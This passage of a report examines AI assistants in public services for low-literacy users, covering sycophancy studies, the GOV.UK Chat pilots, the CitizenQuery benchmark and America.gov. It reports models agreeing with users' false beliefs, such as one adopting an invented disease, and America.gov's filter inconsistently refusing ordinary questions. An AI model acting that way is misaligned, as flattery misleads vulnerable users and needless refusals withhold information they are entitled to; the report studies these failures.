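Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate assistant lower than the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate assistant and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with people as much as they wanted.

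The policy questions had no correct answer and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so these people were not choosing false answers over true ones. The accurate assistant may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not separate its tone from its willingness to disagree. If tone was the problem, developers could make the assistant more popular without making it less accurate. But users who can't check an answer can often report only how satisfied they are, and a developer who compared these versions by satisfaction alone would have chosen a less accurate one.

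### Whether agreement depends on who is asking

Carol would be worse off than other users if assistants agreed more readily with people like her. The best evidence on real users instead points to context from a user's earlier conversations as a cause of sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models respond to ten personal dilemmas in which the person asking was at fault, both with no background information and with a short profile drawn from a student's conversations. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the person had done something wrong.

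| Model | Sycophantic answers without a profile | Change with a profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The profile made a large difference in three of the models, but the students' gender and political views made no significant difference in any. Jain and colleagues suggest that part of the rise came from the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer. Llama 4 Scout agreed more when it had the full conversations, and even with unrelated ones that revealed nothing about the student. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either the profile or the student's conversations, so an assistant can evidently remember a user without agreeing with them more.

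This is limited evidence against the idea that models single out particular kinds of people to agree with. With only 38 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between groups. All of them were college students, and the study did not compare them by education or literacy. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that no trait they measured changed how strongly sycophancy affected people, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. They measured age, gender, race, personality, familiarity with AI and how often people used it, but not education or literacy.

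Nobody seems to have published a test in which people state the same false health belief and only their literacy differs. Some models gave less accurate answers to users described as less educated, but those users did not state a belief for the model to agree with. Triage advice also became less urgent when relatives played down the symptoms, although the relatives' literacy did not vary. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests medical sycophancy by varying the patient's persona and how wrong the patient's belief is, from a correct diagnosis to an invented disease. In its main example, Gemma 3 27B starts with the correct diagnosis but replaces it with the non-existent "Vorliera syndrome" as soon as the patient suggests it.

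The nearest attempt to account for literacy is by Song and colleagues, who simulated users with three levels of health literacy and varying conviction in their false beliefs. But they studied when a model should ask a question before correcting someone, not whether it gives in more easily to people with low literacy.

The result of a direct test is hard to predict. People with low health literacy may state more false beliefs, which would give an assistant more opportunities to agree with them. But a model might explain more and defer less to someone who seems uninformed, which would fit the result for customers who said they didn't understand. Some people will state no belief at all. Carol's original message only asked what she could take for the pain, so the assistant had nothing to agree with, and the assistant's failure to mention a clot would have had some other cause.

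### Whether training users helps

Since people seldom notice sycophancy, one remedy is to teach them about it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried this with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. The participants ranked items by their importance for survival in imaginary emergencies, first alone and then in a final version after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

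Everyone watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other learned how to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the question, asking the assistant to criticise their ideas and requesting evidence.

The anti-sycophancy training did not make participants' final rankings more accurate. Participants who began with more wrong items received advice that contained more wrong items, and the training did not reduce the share of their mistakes that the assistant repeated (p = 0.71). It did make the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the participant had, with odds about a quarter of what the comparison group's results would predict (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73).

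Because both groups saw the introductory video, the study can't show whether it helped by itself. Koyuturk and colleagues also call their results preliminary, and a larger study might detect a small improvement in accuracy. They suggest that the assistant may have repeated users' mistakes because language models tend to reuse what is already in the conversation, rather than because of sycophancy. If so, asking for honest criticism may not be enough to keep a user's mistake out of the answer.

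Leaving assumptions out of the question could work better, but the user first has to recognise them as assumptions. Carol may think "ive pulled a muscle" is as much a fact as "my leg hurts". A developer could help by training the assistant to treat a self-diagnosis as a guess and to ask what she has noticed about her leg.

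## AI assistants in public services

ChatGPT answers a question about a benefit from what it learned in training or finds on the web. Governments have begun to offer assistants that instead typically search official guidance for the passages that best match the question, then instruct a language model to answer only from those passages. The user gets a short answer with links to the guidance. If the search finds nothing suitable, or the question is outside the service's scope, the assistant declines to answer.

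Having an assistant answer from official text should make invented answers rarer, but it also makes the user's wording matter more, because the model receives only the passages that the search finds. Someone who types "money for bad back" needs the search to find Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit whose name mentions neither illness nor disability.

Mistakes can also do more harm here, because a wrong answer from a government assistant can keep a person from claiming a benefit, tax refund or treatment they may be entitled to. The same government decides the claim, so a user could reasonably take "you can't get this" as an official decision, when it is only a language model's summary of the rules.

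### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, including tax, benefits and visas. The fullest account of its performance, the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describes two public pilots over 18 months. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK phone app.

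Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. Many of the answers that failed this strict test were correct but covered only part of the question.

A partial answer may do little harm to someone who notices what is missing. Suppose a man asks how to appeal against a benefit decision, and the assistant explains the form but leaves out the deadline. He will look for the date if he has appealed before, but otherwise he may think he has been told everything and post the form too late.

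During the web pilot, GDS noticed that other users got no answer because they phrased questions in ways that GOV.UK Chat could not answer with confidence. The team then had it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope, but GDS does not give the earlier rate, so it is unclear how much the clarifying questions helped.

The two headline figures are more informative together. If the 90% applies to the questions that GOV.UK Chat answers, then out of every 100 questions within its scope,

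100 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79

get a fully accurate answer. About nine get an answer with an error or omission, and 12 get none. People who don't know the official terms are probably overrepresented among those 12, since phrasing was one cause of the problem. But the published results don't show who asked the unanswered questions.

### Who took part, and what GDS measured

GDS recruited for the app pilot through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying apps before release, so participants needed an iPhone and had to be willing to install unfinished software. This excluded everyone with an Android phone, including most people with a cheap smartphone. It probably also excluded most people who find apps difficult.

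The web pilot was much larger. Ninety-nine people each attempted five timed tasks, 15 kept a diary for a week, and 576 answered a survey. GDS also scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand. For the app, it observed 12 people from three user groups. The timed tasks and observations could have shown whether people with weak digital skills got stuck, but GDS reports no results by digital skill, literacy or education.

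Satisfaction is also hard to judge. Of the 45 app users who responded to a follow-up survey, 33 (73%) found GOV.UK Chat useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied with it. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%, even if the respondents were typical of everyone in the app pilot. They probably were not, since people who gave up after one confusing answer had little reason to fill in a survey.

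Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that users accepted this wait but were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. The team is considering showing the start of an answer before the rest is ready. This might especially help nervous users, who may think that a screen left blank for ten seconds has stopped working.

GOV.UK Chat warns users that it can make mistakes and makes it easy to check an answer against its source. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, told a reader that new app users see three messages, which explain what the service is for, remind them to double-check its answers, and explain how it uses their conversations. Many participants liked being able to check. But some people ask an assistant because they couldn't follow the official guidance, and a link to the source sends them back to it.

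GDS also recorded 508 attempts to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and the system's safeguards stopped them all. Cases where an honest user misreads a correct answer are harder to count, because the conversation looks successful.

### The launch in May 2026

In May 2026, GDS added GOV.UK Chat to the public version of the app. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, equivalent to about 1% of British adults. Users sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's online account system, and can then opt in to the assistant. It runs on Anthropic's Claude and draws on about 80,000 pages of guidance.

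The app's official page, the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), offers versions for Apple and Android phones, so the public service is no longer limited to iPhones, as the pilot was. GDS planned to start testing ways of offering GOV.UK Chat across the main website later in 2026, and it is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users as well as answering questions.

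An app that people must download, sign in to and opt in to will attract confident users first. If accuracy and satisfaction stay high in the first year, that will be weak evidence of how well the assistant would work for the 8 million British adults without basic digital skills. Trying the assistant on the website would be a better test, because people arrive there from search engines with a problem to solve, and many have never heard of the app.

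### What ordinary chatbots do with the same questions

People will also keep asking general chatbots about benefits and tax. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Open Data Institute in London, tested how well 11 models answer such questions. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers in 16 subject areas. They modelled the questions on how people ask for advice on Reddit and similar forums.

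The models answered without searching the web, so the test measured their recall of government guidance. Seven models each answered 7,355 questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score combines precision (the share of claims that the reference supports) with coverage (the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1):

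score = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

The table shows six of the 11 models. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the reference answer.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Extra claims | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
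| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

A typical answer scored well, but every model's average was below its median because a minority of answers were very poor. The gap was widest for ChatGPT 5.2, which had the best median in the table but only the fifth-best average. After five good answers, a user who can't check them has good reason to trust the sixth, and it will probably look no different if it is wrong.

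The scores are not percentages of correct answers, and they may be generous to long ones. Suppose a reference answer contains ten facts. An answer from Claude 4.5 Haiku would then make about 27 claims. If each supported claim matched a different fact, no more than ten of the 27 could count, and the highest possible score would be

2 × 0.37 × 1 ÷ (0.37 + 1) = 0.54

Yet Claude's median score was 0.92. The judging model must often have matched several claims to the same fact, or accepted claims that were not in the reference. Some of this was probably repetition, since Majithia and colleagues say the longest answers contained tables and repeated or loosely related information. They checked a sample of 100 outputs by hand and mostly agreed with the judging model, but the score still does not seem to penalise length as much as they intended.

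A longer answer is harder to use even when the extra claims are true. The average reference answer is about 500 characters, or a short paragraph. An adult with low literacy would have to find the fact they need among 27 claims, some of them in a table.

Asking for shorter answers may not solve this. The researchers repeated the test after showing the models three examples of suitably brief answers. Six models made fewer claims, and five of those six also scored lower. Most drops were small (Claude's average fell from 0.87 to 0.86), but the models evidently cut some useful facts along with the padding.

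### Hardly any refusals

No model refused more than 1.4% of the questions in the first test. The refusal detector wrongly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above zero.

The benchmark counted a response as an answer even if it included a disclaimer or advised the user to consult an expert, so it does not measure how often models sent people elsewhere. It counted a response as a refusal if it corrected a mistaken assumption without answering the question. Refusals were rare, so models hardly ever gave such corrections, though few of the questions may have contained a mistake to correct.

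GOV.UK Chat, by comparison, leaves 12% of questions within its scope unanswered. The two tests used different questions, but a gap this wide suggests a real difference in design. General chatbots nearly always answer, even when their knowledge of the rules is poor, while GOV.UK Chat gives no answer when its confidence is low. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat is also more accurate than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but does not publish the consumer assistants' scores. Whether it is worth leaving more questions unanswered depends on how many wrong answers this prevents and on what people do when they get no answer.

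Each CitizenQuery question has an invented asker with one of five levels of education and one of three levels of digital literacy. Majithia and colleagues do not report separate scores for these levels. Other researchers could calculate them because most of the dataset is public, but Qwen generated the questions, so they may differ from what such people would write.

### America.gov and the limits of official sources

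The United States launched its own assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It bases its answers on official federal sources. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the developers used Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok to help build it, and that the site was not yet connected to federal agencies' services. It could therefore explain a benefit but not accept a claim. The head of the project expects it to start completing tasks in 2027.

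Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. It got some right and some wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Gounder chose contested topics, so the results can't provide an error rate for everyday questions. But they do show that restricting an assistant to government sources doesn't make it reliable on health, and that it took a specialist in infectious disease to find the errors.

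On launch day, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. The site's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Legum describes one answer that contradicted President Trump's claim that the United States had required children to have 72 vaccine injections. According to the answer, the CDC issues guidance to clinicians, and combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered.

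Official sources are a better standard for judging an assistant's answers about benefits than about medicine. A government sets the rules of a benefit, so an answer that matches its guidance is very likely to be right. But a government doesn't decide whether a drug works, so if official health guidance is wrong or out of date, an assistant that repeats it accurately will mislead people and still score 100% in a test against that guidance.

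America.gov also changed its behaviour within hours. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the site at first answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". Legum got an answer about grocery prices in the morning and a refusal in the afternoon, and found the site answering such questions again by evening. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the next day some users got answers about the 2020 election while others got refusals.

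Few people need a government assistant to tell them who won an election, but a filter that blocks such questions could also block practical questions on political topics, such as whether an immigrant can get free vaccinations. The person asking couldn't tell whether the assistant refused because of a filter, because it lacked the information, or because they weren't entitled to the vaccinations, so they would have no reason to try again later that day.

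So far, only journalists seem to have published tests of America.gov. A related government tool is the AI nutrition adviser on realfood.gov. CHIBE, a centre for health incentives and behavioural economics at the University of Pennsylvania, features comments on it from Alyssa Moran, who studies nutrition policy there. Moran thinks AI could provide tailored nutrition advice cheaply and conveniently, but warns that models tend to repeat stereotypes about eating and weight. Moran also thinks models need much more testing on nutrition questions before the public uses them widely.

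### What each kind of mistake costs

The same mistake can cost some people far more than others. Suppose a disability benefit pays £75 a week from the date of the claim, and people can get it while working. Ruth and Carol both work part-time and have back trouble that would qualify them. Ruth is used to official guidance and follows the links under the assistant's answers. Carol finds the guidance too hard to read and relies on what the assistant tells her.

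All the delays in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the costs arise.

| Reply | Cost to Ruth | Cost to Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | None | None |
| Wrong answer: "You can't claim if you work" | Reads the rule and claims a day late: £11 | Learns the truth from a colleague after 26 weeks: £1,950 |
| Refusal | Finds the page herself and claims a day late: £11 | Phones a week later: £75 |
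| Hedge: "It depends, so speak to an adviser" | Reads the rule and claims a day late: £11 | Sees an adviser after three weeks: £225 |
| Agreement with her belief that workers can't claim | Reads the rule and claims a day late: £11 | Learns the truth after a year: £3,900 |

Agreement harms Carol the most because she now has two reasons to believe the same mistake, and one of them seems to come from the government. She is also less likely to mention it to a colleague who might correct her. The assistant could reinforce her mistake even if it had no tendency to flatter. If Carol writes "cant get disability money cos i work, is there anything else", the assistant may search for other kinds of help and miss the page that would show she is wrong. Its reply could then leave her mistake uncorrected even if everything in it is true and comes from official guidance.

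The assistant can also err in the other direction, by telling Carol that she qualifies for something when she doesn't. She may then spend an evening on a form and get a rejection letter, which is frustrating, and serious if she has already spent the money. But she at least learns of the mistake. Someone who never claims because they were wrongly told they don't qualify gets no such letter, which is why Majithia and colleagues describe the harm from misinformation in this field as likely to be invisible.

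The figures also show when an unsure assistant should refuse. For Carol, a wrong answer costs £1,950 and a refusal costs £75, so refusing is cheaper if the chance of a wrong answer is above

75 ÷ 1,950 = 3.8%

A refusal harms Ruth as much as a wrong answer does, so she loses nothing by getting an answer, however unsure the assistant is. A service that uses one confidence threshold for everybody will therefore either give Carol answers that are too uncertain for her or refuse Ruth too often.

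This assumes that Carol phones after a refusal. If half the people in her position give up instead and go 26 weeks without the money, the average cost of a refusal becomes

0.5 × £75 + 0.5 × £1,950 = £1,012.50

and refusing is cheaper only when the chance of a wrong answer is above 52%. The same refusal can be a sensible precaution or a serious failure, depending on whether a phone number comes with it and somebody answers. A hedge works in much the same way: if Carol takes "speak to an adviser" as a polite no, it costs her as much as the wrong answer did.

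### Phone lines, face-to-face help and handover

Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. The assistant can't yet connect them to one. The Government Digital Service is working towards passing users to the right department's staff within the same interface, but describes this as a longer-term aim.

At least three members of the public used the comments under its blog post to ask for help with their own cases. One needed a letter about a payment for their children, and another wanted to sort out a council tax bill. The third was having trouble verifying their identity with Companies House, the register of British firms, and had been sent to One Login, which people also use to sign in to the GOV.UK app. General guidance would not have solved any of these problems, because someone needed to look at the person's records. The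 comment section was probably the easiest place they could find to ask.

The British government hopes that GOV.UK Chat will also relieve its phone lines. Trendall reports that some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and that the assistant could deal with up to half of the queries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Staff would then have more time for complex cases, and people who can't use the assistant could spend less time waiting on the phone.

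When an AI assistant takes over simple calls to a public service, the waiting time for the remaining callers depends on how many staff are left. Suppose a call centre gets 50,000 simple calls and 50,000 complex ones every day, and a simple call takes four minutes and a complex one 12. If the assistant takes over every simple call, the number of calls falls by half, but the work falls by only a quarter, from 800,000 minutes to 600,000. A department that halved its staff to match the number of calls would leave the remaining callers waiting longer than before. In practice, those callers would include most people with low digital literacy, because they would still phone with simple questions as well as complex ones.

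Face-to-face help has advantages that chatbots and phone lines cannot match. An adviser at a library or advice centre can read the letter a person has brought, notice that the person has misunderstood it, and fill in the form with them. A visitor might not know which benefit to ask about, but an adviser who saw them sit down with difficulty could ask about their back.

Advisers could use an assistant on people's behalf. A librarian could type the question into GOV.UK Chat in official terms, check the linked page and explain the answer aloud. Carol would get a quick answer without having to judge it herself. This would also suit the roughly 2.2 million British adults who already depend on other people to go online for them. But it needs a trained person and an open library, so it would save less money than an assistant that people use alone.

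Speech could help some people who struggle with text. If Carol could ask her question aloud, her spelling would no longer matter, and she might mention more than she would bother to type. Listening to the answer is harder, because she would have to remember what came first and couldn't go back to a sentence or skip to the end. An average CitizenQuery reference answer would take about half a minute to read aloud, and one with 27 claims instead of ten could take a minute and a half. A human adviser would normally stop after the first sentence to check whether the caller had understood.

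A good handover has to happen before the user gives up. It should pass on what the person has already typed, since someone who took ten minutes to write three sentences may not be willing to start again. It should also be available after the assistant has given an answer, because people who have misunderstood a reply don't know they need help. Someone who can't sign in to the GOV.UK app can't use a handover button inside it, so they have to be able to find the phone number without logging in.
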